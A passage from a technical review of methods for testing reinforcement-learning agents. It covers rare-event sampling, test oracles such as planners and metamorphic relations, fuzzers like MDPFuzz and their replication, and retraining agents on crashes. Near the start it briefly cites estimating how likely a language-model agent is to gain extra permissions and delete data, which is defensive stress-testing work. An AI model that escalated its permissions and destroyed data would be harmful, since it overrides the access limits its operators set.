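As with a car or a drone, sampling can miss a region. If the guide score favours only some of the ways an event can happen, the copy will neglect the others. Yang and colleagues monitor the effective sample size, a common diagnostic that compares the weights of the observed events and equals 1 when they are all the same. They warn that it cannot show whether the sample covers every way the event can happen. In the campaign with the overlooked region, all 200 observed failures had a weight of 0.002, so the diagnostic would have been 1 even though half of the risk was missing.

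A guide score that is too broad does less damage. For an event in which an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring only the delete command. Many outputs would contain the command without the extra permissions, which would waste samples but would not hide any failures.

So far they have tested only GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, because checking hundreds of estimates on a larger model would take too much computation. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which an outside tester of a commercial model usually lacks. Nobody can calculate the true probability of an event such as a deleted database from token probabilities, the way they can for a single word, so the tester would have to trust that the guide score covers every route to the deletion.

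## Deciding whether a failure is the agent's fault

Testers have to decide which episodes failed before they can count failures. This is often easy for ordinary software because they know the right answer in advance, such as that a program adding 2 and 3 should return 5. But nobody has worked out what a good driver would do in a generated driving scene, or whether even a perfect driver could get through it. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. It predates modern machine learning; Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable programs" in 1982.

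At one minute per episode, an expert would need more than three and a half working years to judge the 445,000 random episodes of the BipedalWalker experiment by hand. Testers therefore need an automatic verdict, and for free text they sometimes get it from another language model.

### Collision checks and reward thresholds

The simplest oracle is a fixed failure condition, such as a collision or a fall. It also counts crashes that no agent could have prevented, which can be common. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) searched from the test states that had led their Lunar Lander agent to crash, and found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. They had generated these states with random sequences of actions, which can leave a lander unable to avoid a crash. Fixed conditions can also be too lenient, as with the walker that passes the test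 by standing still.

The usual alternative is a threshold on total reward. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses one for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing up to a target height, losing a point for every step. A score below −100 counts as a failure. If the fastest possible swing from some starting position takes 105 steps, even a perfect agent fails there, while an agent that takes 95 steps when 70 would be enough still passes.

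A score threshold can also pass a worse outcome and fail a better one. Suppose BipedalWalker earns 300 points spread evenly over the course and loses 100 for a fall. A robot that falls just before the finish scores about 200, and one that stops safely halfway scores about 150. A threshold of 175 passes the robot that fell and fails the one that stayed upright, while a fall check does the opposite.

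### Bugs and avoidable failures

Both oracles ignore what was achievable. According to Mazouni and colleagues, Steinmetz and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a policy has a bug if another policy does better. To make this precise, the tester first chooses an objective, such as total reward or simply success. Let $J(\pi, s)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and let $J^*(s)$ be the best average score that any policy can achieve from there. The gap is

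$$\Delta(s) = J^*(s) - J(\pi, s).$$

The gap is never negative, and $s$ is a bug if the gap is positive. For example, when the objective rewards speed, a walker that crosses the course in 20 seconds has a bug if another policy could cross it in 15.

If the objective is 1 for success and 0 for failure, both terms are 0 or 1 in a deterministic simulator. The gap is then 1 only if the agent fails and some other policy would have succeeded, which makes the failure avoidable. If the agent fails and the gap is 0, no policy could have succeeded. When the outcome depends on chance, $J$ is the probability of success, and the gap is the agent's failure probability minus the lowest achievable one. This is how Eniser and colleagues define a bug.

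A collision check does not distinguish crashes the agent could have avoided from crashes it could not. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from a wall, with no room to swerve. It could stop within 25 metres by braking at 8 metres per second squared, but its policy accelerates at 3 metres per second squared and hits the wall. The agent could have avoided this crash. If a lorry instead runs into a second car from behind while it is boxed in at a red light, no policy could have prevented the collision.

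The gap also shows when the first car went wrong. After accelerating for about half a second, the car has 29 metres left and can no longer stop in time. From then on the gap is zero, even though the impact is more than a second away. A tester who starts an episode from one of these later states will see a crash but won't find a bug, because the crash is already unavoidable.

The gap between the optimal score $J^*$ and the agent's score can rarely be computed exactly. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* that deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning itself. But a lower bound on $J^*$ is enough to show that the gap is positive if the bound exceeds the agent's score. Differential testing gets this bound from a different policy or a search procedure, while metamorphic testing uses the same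 policy's score in a harder situation.

### A planner as the reference

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares the results. If a reference policy $\pi'$ scores higher than the agent from the same state, then $J^*(s) \ge J(\pi', s) > J(\pi, s)$, and the state is a bug. If the reference does no better, the test does not show whether the agent could have done better.

Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, use a planner as the reference. Their tool, AIProbe, works in three steps:

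1. It generates 10,000 test configurations, each with a start and a goal.
2. For each configuration, a planner searches for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely. The planner can use the same actions as the agent but has no access to its policy. It tries sequences in the simulator, observes where they lead, and backs up when one ends in a forbidden state.
3. It runs the agent on the same configurations. If the agent fails where the planner succeeded, AIProbe blames the agent. If the planner establishes that there is no solution, AIProbe blames the configuration.

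Mehta and colleagues also planted defects in the agents, for example by removing information an agent needed. The table gives averages for three of their five domains.

| Domain | Solvable | Unsolvable | No verdict | Agent errors, original agent | Agent errors, agent with missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava: cross a grid without stepping on deadly cells | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 0 | 2,138 |
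| Cooperative navigation: three agents share out three landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | 13 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Flappy Bird: fly through gaps between pipes | 1,375 | 933 | about 7,700 | 268 | 833 |

In Lava, the original agent failed 6,815 times, always on an unsolvable configuration. A fixed failure condition would have counted these failures as faults, although the agent made no mistakes.

The method is less convincing in larger worlds. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on three-quarters of the configurations, even with an hour and a half for each. Some of its "unsolvable" verdicts are also doubtful. Mehta and colleagues compared the planner with breadth-first search, which tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on. With 30 minutes per configuration, the two methods agreed exactly in Lava, but in Flappy Bird breadth-first search found 20 unsolvable configurations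 and AIProbe's planner found 817. The planner tries only a sample of action sequences, so it may have missed solutions to some of the 817. In those cases, a real fault in the agent could go undetected.

AIProbe gave no verdicts on BipedalWalker, although the agent failed on about 7,900 of the 10,000 configurations. The planner works only if the same actions have the same effect every time, and the physics engine is not fully deterministic.

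A planner that tries actions in the simulator also has foresight that the agent lacks. BipedalWalker's agent sees only the ground within range of its lidar, while a planner can fall into a distant pit, return to an earlier state and approach the pit differently. The planner's success proves that the course is passable, but not that a policy limited to the agent's sensors could have passed it.

### A reference trained on the agent's own records

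Training a second policy from scratch may take as long as training the agent did. Delta, a tool by He and colleagues, avoids this. It first spends two hours testing the agent for crashes and saves every step. It then trains a "challenger" policy on these records by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed data without new episodes. It runs both policies from the same starting points and reports a bug wherever the challenger earns more reward.

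In five small control tasks, the best type of challenger exposed an average of 2,518 bugs per task in two hours. A challenger can be useful even if it isn't better than the agent overall. In Acrobot, the challengers scored an average of −84.2, slightly worse than the agent's −81.3, but they did better than the agent from about 5,450 starts.

The bug counts probably make the agents look worse than they are. He and colleagues set the minimum margin to zero, so finishing one step sooner counts as much as preventing a fall. Two policies of similar quality will each beat the other from many starts. The bugs also cluster, and in Mountain Car 3,752 of them fell into 58 cells of a grid laid over the possible starts. They were still useful for repair, since fine-tuning the agents on the challengers' better episodes raised the average reward in all five tasks. The reward rose 12% for a simulated two-legged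 walker, and a new two-hour search found 105 crashes, down from 252.

He and colleagues argue that the agent is confirmed to be near-optimal if the challenger fails to outperform it. That seems too generous, because the challenger learned from records of the agent's actions, and the training method that worked best keeps it close to those actions. If the agent never brakes in some situation, the records contain no example of braking there, and the challenger will probably not brake either.

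Delta also takes the reward function as given. Mehta and colleagues tested a Lava agent whose reward function had no penalty for stepping on lava, and AIProbe attributed 2,138 failures to the agent because AIProbe's planner looked for safe routes. Under Delta's rule, an agent that takes the shortest route through the lava could get the highest possible reward and be counted as having no bugs.

An independently trained reference can share the agent's weaknesses too. Kang and colleagues count a crash only if a second policy survives the same configuration. In CARLA, this reference policy fails on 2.5% of random configurations and the tested agent on 7.2%, so the check could miss up to about a third of the agent's failures if the two fail on the same configurations.

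### Comparing the agent with itself

Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced in 1998, needs no second policy. It replaces the missing answer with a relation between two answers. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, define a metamorphic relation for a program $P$ as a rule that holds for all inputs $x$ and $y$:

$$r_i(x, y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y)).$$

A tester can find errors without knowing the correct output by checking whether related inputs give outputs that are related as they should be. For example, an adding program must give the same result for $a + b$ as for $b + a$, whatever the sum is. If the results differ, the program is wrong, but matching results don't prove it correct, since a program that always returns 7 would also pass.

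Earlier tests of driving software applied this idea to single decisions, with rules such as "slow down by 25% in rain". To write such a rule, the tester must know how the correct action changes. Eniser and colleagues extended metamorphic testing to whole episodes of a policy. Their rule requires much less knowledge: if an agent succeeds in a hard situation, it should also succeed in an easier version of it.

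A state $t$ is "easier" than a state $s$, or relaxes it, if for every policy $\pi_s$ there is a policy $\pi_t$ that succeeds from $t$ under all the random events under which $\pi_s$ succeeds from $s$. On a motorway, removing a car ahead of the agent relaxes the state, because the agent can drive as it would have with the car there.

If the agent does worse on the easier state, then

$$J(\pi, t) < J(\pi, s) \le J^*(s) \le J^*(t).$$

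The first inequality is the test result. The second holds because no policy can beat the best one, and the third because $t$ relaxes $s$. The agent therefore scores below the best achievable value at $t$, so we can conclude that $t$ is a bug without computing $J^*$.

Eniser and colleagues tried this on three agents: a car on a two-lane highway, a lunar lander and BipedalWalker. Their program made a state easier by removing a car, lowering the lunar surface or smoothing the ground, and harder by doing the reverse. Whenever the agent failed, the program tested it on up to 500 slightly harder versions of the same state, and a single success showed that the original failure was avoidable. The changes had to be small, because an agent that fails in one situation is unlikely to succeed in a much harder one.

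The highway task was simple enough to compute the correct verdicts. With the random events held fixed, an average of 79.8 test states led to avoidable failures, and the method identified 71.2 of them. A cruder rule, under which the agent should choose the same first action in both versions, identified only 40.3. The program found many more bugs by starting from states where the agent succeeded and making them easier.

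Someone still had to design these changes by hand for each task. Eisenhut and colleagues later derived them automatically for planning problems.

### Relations that do not hold

A tester who wrongly assumes that one state is easier than another may blame the agent for an unavoidable failure. Removing a car doesn't make the highway task harder, because the other cars keep their speed and lane. If they reacted to each other, removing a slow car could let a faster one move up and block the agent's only way out, so the supposedly easier state might be impossible to survive.

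In a deterministic world, however, $t$ relaxes $s$ under this definition whenever $t$ is solvable. A tester who misjudges which of two solvable states is harder will still draw the right conclusion, because any failure on a solvable state is avoidable.

Tests based on relations between actions are riskier. Gross and colleagues give the example of doubling gravity in a landing task and requiring the agent to use more thrust. An agent that hovers wastefully in normal gravity but comes straight down in doubled gravity could land safely with less total thrust, and the test would flag it. Mazouni and colleagues raise a similar concern about tests that add rain or fog to a camera image and require the same steering. The change may alter the correct steering, so the test can report correct behaviour as an error.

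### Chance and repeated runs

Even a valid relation can appear to fail by chance. Suppose an agent crashes 5% of the time on an easy road and 10% of the time on a hard one, which is consistent with the relation. If the tester runs the agent once on each road, there is still a 4.5% chance that it will crash on the easy road and survive the hard one.

One remedy is to fix the simulator's random seed, so that each run faces the same random events. If the agent fails under a given seed and another policy would have succeeded under the same seed, Eniser and colleagues call the run a "seed-bug". This label relies on hindsight. For example, a driver who takes a blind bend at a sensible speed and hits a stopped car would have a seed-bug if a driver who happened to change lanes would have avoided the crash. Hindsight made little difference in Lunar Lander, where 98% of the seed-bugs also counted as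 bugs when the program ran each state 50 times.

Testing each state with a single seed also misses many bugs. In the highway task, the exact calculation found about 589 bugs when it included all possible random events, but only 80 avoidable failures under the one seed chosen for each state. In the other states, the agent happened to succeed under that seed.

Repeated runs estimate the failure probabilities directly, but chance differences between the estimates can produce false bug reports. Eniser and colleagues used 50 runs per state and compared each state with up to 500 harder ones. Suppose that no policy can crash less than 10% of the time in a given state, and that the agent crashes exactly 10% of the time there and in all the harder versions. The state is not a bug. Yet even if the agent crashes only twice in 50 runs there, it has a 3.4% chance of crashing fewer times in each harder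 version. Among 500 harder versions, this will almost certainly happen at least once, and the program will report a bug. Repeating the comparison for only the suspicious pair, with fresh runs and a significance test, would remove most of these errors. Eniser and colleagues left such statistical methods to future work.

For noisy environments, He and colleagues run the agent and the challenger five times each from every start. They then use the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all ten rewards and calculates how often the challenger's would rank at least that high by chance. There are 252 ways to divide ten ranks between two groups of five, and 12 of them rank the challenger's rewards high enough to pass the test's 5% limit. If the two policies are equally good from some start, the test will therefore report a bug 4.8% of the time.

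Delta reported 88 bugs in two hours on a one-legged hopping robot in random wind. Chance alone would produce that many reports from about 1,850 starting points where the agent and the challenger don't really differ. But chance probably doesn't explain all 88, because three other search methods reported only 25 to 32 bugs with the same challenger, test and time limit.

### Gimitest

Gimitest, the open-source tool by Gross and colleagues, handles much of the programming for such tests. Most reinforcement learning environments have a "reset" function, which starts an episode, and a "step" function, which carries out an action. Gimitest wraps both, so the tester can add code that changes or checks the environment before and after each call. To run a metamorphic test, the tester changes the starting state after a reset and compares the outcomes with and without the change. The tester can use the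 same mechanism to search for configurations in which the agent fails, add noise to its observations and record detailed logs, with one agent or several.

Gross and colleagues used Gimitest to apply Eniser and colleagues' method to Cart Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They made states easier by reducing the pole's initial tilt and found more than 100 bugs. The tester still has to supply the relation, and Gimitest will run the test even if that relation is wrong.

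The tool does not yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not studied it with third-party simulators such as CARLA. Parallel runs would matter most with such simulators, because comparing one CARLA failure with 500 harder versions, at 50 runs each and 18 seconds per episode, would take more than five days.

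## Generating starting conditions by sampling, spacing and mutation

The simplest way to generate configurations is to draw them at random, usually with every permitted value equally likely. Random testing needs no training, tuning or feedback, so nearly all the computing time goes into running the agent. Lin and colleagues trained agents for four simulated tasks. Each agent failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, so finding the first failure would take about 440 to 1,800 tests on average.

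Other methods use earlier tests to choose new ones, with the aim of finding failures sooner. Spacing methods use only the starting conditions of the earlier tests, while fuzzing also uses their results.

### Keeping tests apart

Tsong Yueh Chen and his colleagues developed adaptive random testing for ordinary software. It assumes that failures cluster, so nearby inputs usually pass or fail together. If every test so far has passed, the next one should therefore be as far from them as possible.

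Spacing has a limited benefit if the tester has no idea where the failures are. Suppose the failures fill a single stretch covering 1% of a line. Random testing needs 100 tests on average to hit it. Each passing test rules out only the stretch positions that would have included it, about 1% of all possible positions, so even perfectly spaced tests need about 50 on average. Spacing alone can save at most half of the tests, and it saves almost nothing if the failures are isolated points.

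Lin and colleagues' Prior Random Testing adds a guess about where the failures are. The spacing rule picks the configuration farthest from its nearest previous test. Suppose a configuration is a single number between 0 and 1, and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test is at 1, which is 0.3 away from the nearest test. The test after that is at 0.5, the midpoint of the widest gap, which is 0.2 away from the nearest test, followed by 0.85.

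The program adds some randomness to this choice. In a gap with midpoint $m$ and half-width $h$, it picks

$$x = m \pm u^{\lambda} h,$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, every point in the gap is equally likely. Lin and colleagues use $\lambda = 20$, which puts the new test within a tenth of the half-width from the midpoint 89% of the time.

With many dimensions, finding the point farthest from all earlier tests takes too much computation. The program therefore builds each new configuration one number at a time:

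1. In each dimension, find the most isolated value by the rule above.
2. Choose the dimension in which that value is the most isolated relative to the permitted range, and fix the new test's value there.
3. Keep only the earlier tests that are close to the new one in that dimension.
4. Repeat with the remaining dimensions until the configuration is complete.

For example, with 100 earlier tests in two dimensions, the program fixes the first number, keeps the ten tests closest to it, and looks for the largest gap among those ten in the second dimension.

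### Difficulty as a guide

A point at the edge of the range has neighbours on only one side, so the spacing rule picks points there early. This suits many control tasks, where the extreme starting conditions are also the most difficult. For example, a lander that starts with a strong sideways push is harder to land than one that starts almost at rest.

Mountain Car is an exception because its hardest start is in the middle of the range. An underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, which is hardest when it starts near the bottom with no speed. Lin and colleagues generate tests as usual and then move them. On a range from 0 to 1, a value $t$ in the lower half becomes $0.5 - t$, and one in the upper half becomes $1.5 - t$. This moves the edges to the middle and preserves the even spacing within each half.

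The table shows how many tests they needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Starts assumed to be hardest | Random testing | Prior Random Testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Cart far from the centre and moving fast, pole tilted and swinging | 492 | 63 | 87% |
| Lunar Lander | Strongest initial pushes | 533 | 70 | 87% |
| Mountain Car | Near the bottom of the valley, no speed | 2,177 | 444 | 80% |
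| Humanoid | Largest deviations from a standing pose | 1,261 | 525 | 58% |

Spacing alone can save at most about half of the tests, so much of the gain in the first three tasks must come from the guess about difficulty. The guess did not have to be exact, since the method still saved 80% of the tests in Mountain Car, where the failures were some distance up the slope from the assumed position.

The saving was smallest for the humanoid, a walking robot whose starting pose and speeds take 47 numbers to describe. A 47-dimensional space has about 140 trillion corners, so a few hundred tests cannot cover its edges, let alone the whole space evenly. Prior Random Testing still did better than random testing there, but its lead over two of the other methods could have been due to chance.

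Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of nine agents, three for each of the simpler tasks, trained with eight different algorithms. Some failures formed solid blocks in the region the researchers had assumed to be difficult. These blocks appeared in agents trained with different algorithms, so they seem to depend more on the task than on how the agent learned it. Other failures were isolated points elsewhere. The assumption about difficulty helps the program find the blocks quickly, but the program finds the isolated points only because it also spreads tests over the rest of the space. A tester who stops at the first failure will therefore usually see one from a block.

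Someone still has to guess which starting conditions make the task harder. For CARLA, Lin and colleagues reasonably suggest that more vehicles do, but a tester who relies on this will be slow to find failures that happen on an empty road.

### Mutating earlier tests

In MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues generate tests by fuzzing, or randomly altering earlier configurations, in six steps:

1. Fill a pool with random configurations, called seeds. Run each seed twice, the second time with a slight change. The difference in reward, divided by the size of the change, is the seed's sensitivity.
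2. Pick a seed at random, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
3. Mutate the seed by adding small random numbers, for example to the positions of the vehicles in CARLA or to the ground types in BipedalWalker.
4. Run an episode from the mutated configuration.
5. If the agent crashes, record the configuration as a failure. Otherwise, add it to the pool if the episode earned less reward than the original seed or went through an unfamiliar sequence of states.
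6. Return to step 2.

The reward rule lets a fuzzer build up a failure in stages. Suppose BipedalWalker's robot falls only if particular obstacles occupy six of the 15 places on the course. With four possible ground types at each place, one random course in 4,096 has all six obstacles. A fuzzer can assemble them a few at a time, as long as each partial combination slows the robot enough to lower its reward.

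In some tasks, the reward doesn't show how close a passing test came to failure. Every successful Cart Pole episode in Lin and colleagues' experiment earned exactly 500 points, and MDPFuzz took 2,341 tests on average to find the first failure, almost five times as many as random testing. In Mountain Car, starting conditions near the failures earned low rewards, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, compared with 444 for Prior Random Testing. However, that count excludes the 2,000 passing tests that filled MDPFuzz's pool. With those included, MDPFuzz needed about as many tests as random testing.

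The second reason for keeping a configuration is novelty. Pang and colleagues estimate how likely an episode's states $s_0, s_1, \ldots$ are, given the episodes already seen:

$$d = p(s_0)\prod_t \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one. The densities come from two Gaussian mixture models (weighted sums of bell curves), one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. If $d$ is below 0.01, the episode counts as new and the program updates both models. In a CARLA example, this calculation took a quarter of a second per episode, while comparing the episode directly with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds.

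Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more crashes in 12 hours with the novelty model than without it. In a test of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the version without the model ran out of useful seeds after about four hours, while the full version went on to find another 37 crashes.

### The replication of MDPFuzz

Mazouni and Gotlieb tried to reproduce this result and found serious errors in the released code. In a navigation task with several agents, the pool stored the final states of episodes instead of their starting states. In BipedalWalker, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. For most tasks, the code also lacked the version without the novelty model, which the original comparison depended on.

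They corrected the errors and gave both versions the same amount of time. The version without the novelty model found more failures in three of the four tasks, all except CARLA. When they left the pool error uncorrected in the navigation task, the version with the novelty model found more failures, as Pang and colleagues had reported, so the error was probably present in the original experiments.

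Mazouni and Gotlieb then rewrote both versions from scratch and tested them on seven tasks. Each version got 5,000 tests per task regardless of running time, so the slower version had no disadvantage. The simpler version still found at least as many failures in every task, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu. The novelty calculation also more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA. They tried 20 other combinations of settings and found none that justified using the calculation.

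The formula itself may be part of the problem. Mazouni and Gotlieb noticed that most of its values were close to either zero or infinity. Multiplying a hundred ratios can be expected to produce such extremes. If each ratio is 0.8, the product is about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and if each is 1.2, it is about 80 million. A small, consistent error in the estimated densities could therefore determine whether an episode counts as new.

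The rest of the method did better, with both versions finding more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks. In the seventh, Lunar Lander, all three methods tied, which was surprising because a grid of four million tests showed that the failures there were clustered. Lin and colleagues' reward maps suggest an explanation. Their Lunar Lander agent passed many starts in the centre of the range despite earning low rewards on them, so a fuzzer that follows low rewards would run many tests there.

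### Other ways to choose the next test

Later methods replaced MDPFuzz's novelty model with other measures. CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, uses two small neural networks. One has random weights that never change. The other learns to reproduce the first one's output on every state that the agent visits. The novelty of a state $s$ is the remaining error,

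$$E(s) = \lVert T(s) - P(s) \rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the fixed network and $P$ the learning one. The error is small for familiar kinds of states, because $P$ has had practice on them, and large for unfamiliar ones. CureFuzz averages it over the whole episode and favours seeds that have led to novel episodes or seem likely to cause crashes.

SeqDivFuzz, by Wang and colleagues (2023), saves time by abandoning episodes that look too similar to earlier ones. At fixed checkpoints, a trained model compares the states so far with those of earlier episodes. The saving could be large if the check is quick, but the program may also abandon an episode that would have ended in a new kind of crash.

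Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) generate configurations with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*. They steer the model towards configurations whose episodes end in unfamiliar states. The approach is attractive when most random configurations would be unrealistic, but training can be unreliable. When Lin and colleagues tried it, the model failed to converge and produced configurations outside the permitted range, which they had to move to the nearest edge of that range. In Mountain Car, the method found a failure in only one of 20 attempts, each of up to 100,000 tests.

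### Six methods under the same conditions

Developers evaluated most of these methods themselves, using different agents, time limits and measures. Kang and colleagues compared them under the same conditions in Mountain Car, BipedalWalker and CARLA. They also included random testing, which earlier papers had often left out, and quality-diversity search, which looks for failures across many types of behaviour. They ran each method for 12 hours, five times per environment, and used the independent reference policy to exclude crashes that might have been unavoidable.

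Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz, citing the replication study. They do not say whether its novelty model was on, but it was probably off, because MDPFuzz ran 81% as many BipedalWalker tests as random testing did. It could hardly have run that many if the novelty calculation had doubled its running time. Its success in this comparison is therefore not evidence for the original novelty model.

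The table shows the average number of unique crashes, with the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| Method | Mountain Car: crashes | BipedalWalker: tests | BipedalWalker: crashes | CARLA: tests | CARLA: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 ± 2% | 359,301 | 11,945 ± 9% | 1,909 | 291 ± 55% |
| Random testing | 5,731 ± 3% | 444,764 | 8,026 ± 1% | 2,377 | 157 ± 5% |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 ± 2% | 131,919 | 7,330 ± 3% | 2,175 | 195 ± 68% |
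| Diffusion model | 1,210 ± 3% | 100,906 | 1,050 ± 5% | 2,380 | 188 ± 9% |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 ± 2% | 87,379 | 1,000 ± 0% | 2,217 | 140 ± 42% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 ± 4% | 7,413 | 97 ± 7% | 2,067 | 77 ± 67% |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments, but only 2% more than random testing in Mountain Car. In CARLA, it averaged almost twice as many crashes as random testing, but results varied widely between runs. With five runs, the difference of 134 crashes is a little under two standard errors, so the CARLA result alone does not establish that MDPFuzz is better.

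The number of initial seeds probably limited CureFuzz's score in BipedalWalker. Kang and colleagues gave every method 1,000 seeds, and CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of the five runs. They also report that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds aggressively and ran out within eight hours. CureFuzz probably discards each seed after its first crash, in which case it could not have scored higher than 1,000. A version that kept its seeds might have found many more crashes.

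Lin and colleagues found that MDPFuzz was often slower than random testing, but they stopped at the first failure, while Kang and colleagues counted all the crashes found in 12 hours. This difference could explain why the results seem to conflict, since a fuzzer may take a long time to reach a dangerous region and then find hundreds of crashes there.

### When throughput beats guidance

The number of crashes a method finds is the number of tests it runs multiplied by the fraction that crash. A method that chooses better tests can still lose if choosing them takes too long. Suppose that an episode takes time $t$, choosing a test takes extra time $g$, and the guidance multiplies the fraction of crashes by $k$. The guidance finds more crashes than random testing only if

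$$k > 1 + \frac{g}{t}.$$

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, quality-diversity search found slightly fewer crashes than random testing in BipedalWalker but more on average in CARLA, where its results varied widely. Guided tests took longer than random ones, so a larger fraction of them had to produce crashes for the search to find as many in the same time. In BipedalWalker, a random test took about 0.10 seconds and a guided one 0.33 seconds, so the fraction had to rise 3.4-fold. It rose 3.1-fold, from 1.8% to 5.6%. In CARLA, a random test took 18.2 seconds and a guided one 19.9 seconds, so a 9% increase would have been enough, and the fraction rose by 36%.

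Kang and colleagues attribute this reversal to complexity, arguing that guidance becomes critical in large search spaces. Judging by their results, the time per episode seems to matter at least as much. Quality-diversity guidance improved the choice of tests far more in BipedalWalker than in CARLA, but its extra computation was almost negligible in CARLA. One could separate the two explanations by artificially slowing down BipedalWalker and checking whether the ranking changes.

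Guidance can also make the choice of tests worse. SeqDivFuzz ran 87% as many CARLA tests as random testing but found only half as many crashes. Kang and colleagues think this is because it searches for unfamiliar states, which often have little to do with crashing. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz ran only a sixtieth as many tests as random testing, and a smaller fraction of them crashed.

Random testing also stops being competitive when failures are too rare for it to find any in the time available. At CARLA's speed, finding the first crash would take 23 days on average if the failure rate were 1 in 110,000, as it was for Uesato and colleagues' humanoid. Guidance that found a crash in a tenth as many tests would be worth using even if each test took twice as long.

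### Different crashes or the same one many times

Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if their starting configurations or sequences of states differed. Moving one car by a few centimetres can be enough to create a new "unique" crash under this rule, so they also clustered the crashes, once by configuration and once by the agent's behaviour, and counted the clusters. In Mountain Car, all six methods had between two and three clusters on both measures. The methods differed more clearly in the other two environments.

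| Method | BipedalWalker: configurations | BipedalWalker: behaviours | CARLA: configurations | CARLA: behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found 291 crashes that fell into only two behavioural clusters, while SeqDivFuzz found 77 that fell into about eight. An engineer diagnosing the car's faults may learn more from the 77. But the ranking depends on the environment. In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes varied only in their configurations, although Kang and colleagues conclude that it is good at exposing varied crash behaviour. Random testing, which does not select for diversity, produced almost as much behavioural diversity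 there as the best method.

Some of these averages are unstable. SeqDivFuzz's score of 8.0 in BipedalWalker has a standard deviation of 76%, and several of the CARLA scores vary almost as much. A cluster is also only a rough indication of what caused a failure. Of the four falls that Kang and colleagues examined in detail, two from one cluster were forward falls at low speed, and two from another were backward falls after the robot failed to regain its footing. This is encouraging, but four falls are too few to validate the measure.

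They also found almost no overlap between the starting conditions that led to crashes under different methods, and recommended combining methods. The recommendation is sensible, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for it, because two methods that explore the same dangerous region will rarely produce exactly the same 66 numbers. Mazouni and Gotlieb instead plotted failures by similarity. In four of their seven tasks, including BipedalWalker, random testing and the two fuzzers found much the same spread of failures. In CARLA, the fuzzers found failures mostly in a few clusters, while random testing found a wider range.

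### Retraining the agent on its crashes

Developers can use the crashes to repair the agent. After Pang and colleagues retrained the ACAS Xu networks on the crashes they had found, the number that MDPFuzz found in 12 hours fell from 139 to 29, and average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts did not change. But MDPFuzz had also generated the retraining examples, so the test does not show whether the networks became safer in other situations.

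Kang and colleagues checked this in BipedalWalker. They fine-tuned the agent on 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from normal episodes, giving each crash step ten times the weight of a normal one. Then they tested every repaired agent with all six methods. The table compares results from the method that had supplied the crashes with results from random testing, which is a more neutral test.

| Source of the crashes | Change in crashes found by the same method | Change in crashes found by random testing |
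|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | −42% | +15% |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% |
| Diffusion model | −14% | +28% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% |
| Random testing | −8% | −8% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% |

Quality-diversity search appears to give the best repair when each method tests the agent retrained on its own crashes, but random testing found more crashes in that agent than before retraining. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the count under all six methods, by between 2% and 80%. CureFuzz's 0% probably means little, since the number of crashes it found barely changed for any of the repaired agents and may again have been close to a ceiling.

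The size of these changes is uncertain. Before retraining, random testing found 4,399 crashes in this experiment, compared with 8,026 in the main comparison. The time limit was the same, and the results of the five main runs differed by only about 1%. Kang and colleagues do not explain the gap, which is larger than most of the changes in the table.

Retraining can also make an agent fail where it used to succeed. On 1,000 random configurations set aside for testing, the original agent and the agent retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes each failed 1.6% of the time. But the original had passed 14 of the 16 configurations that the retrained agent failed, so retraining introduced about as many failures as it fixed, at least on this small sample. The agent retrained on random crashes failed more often, at 2.6%.

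### Predicting a crash during the episode

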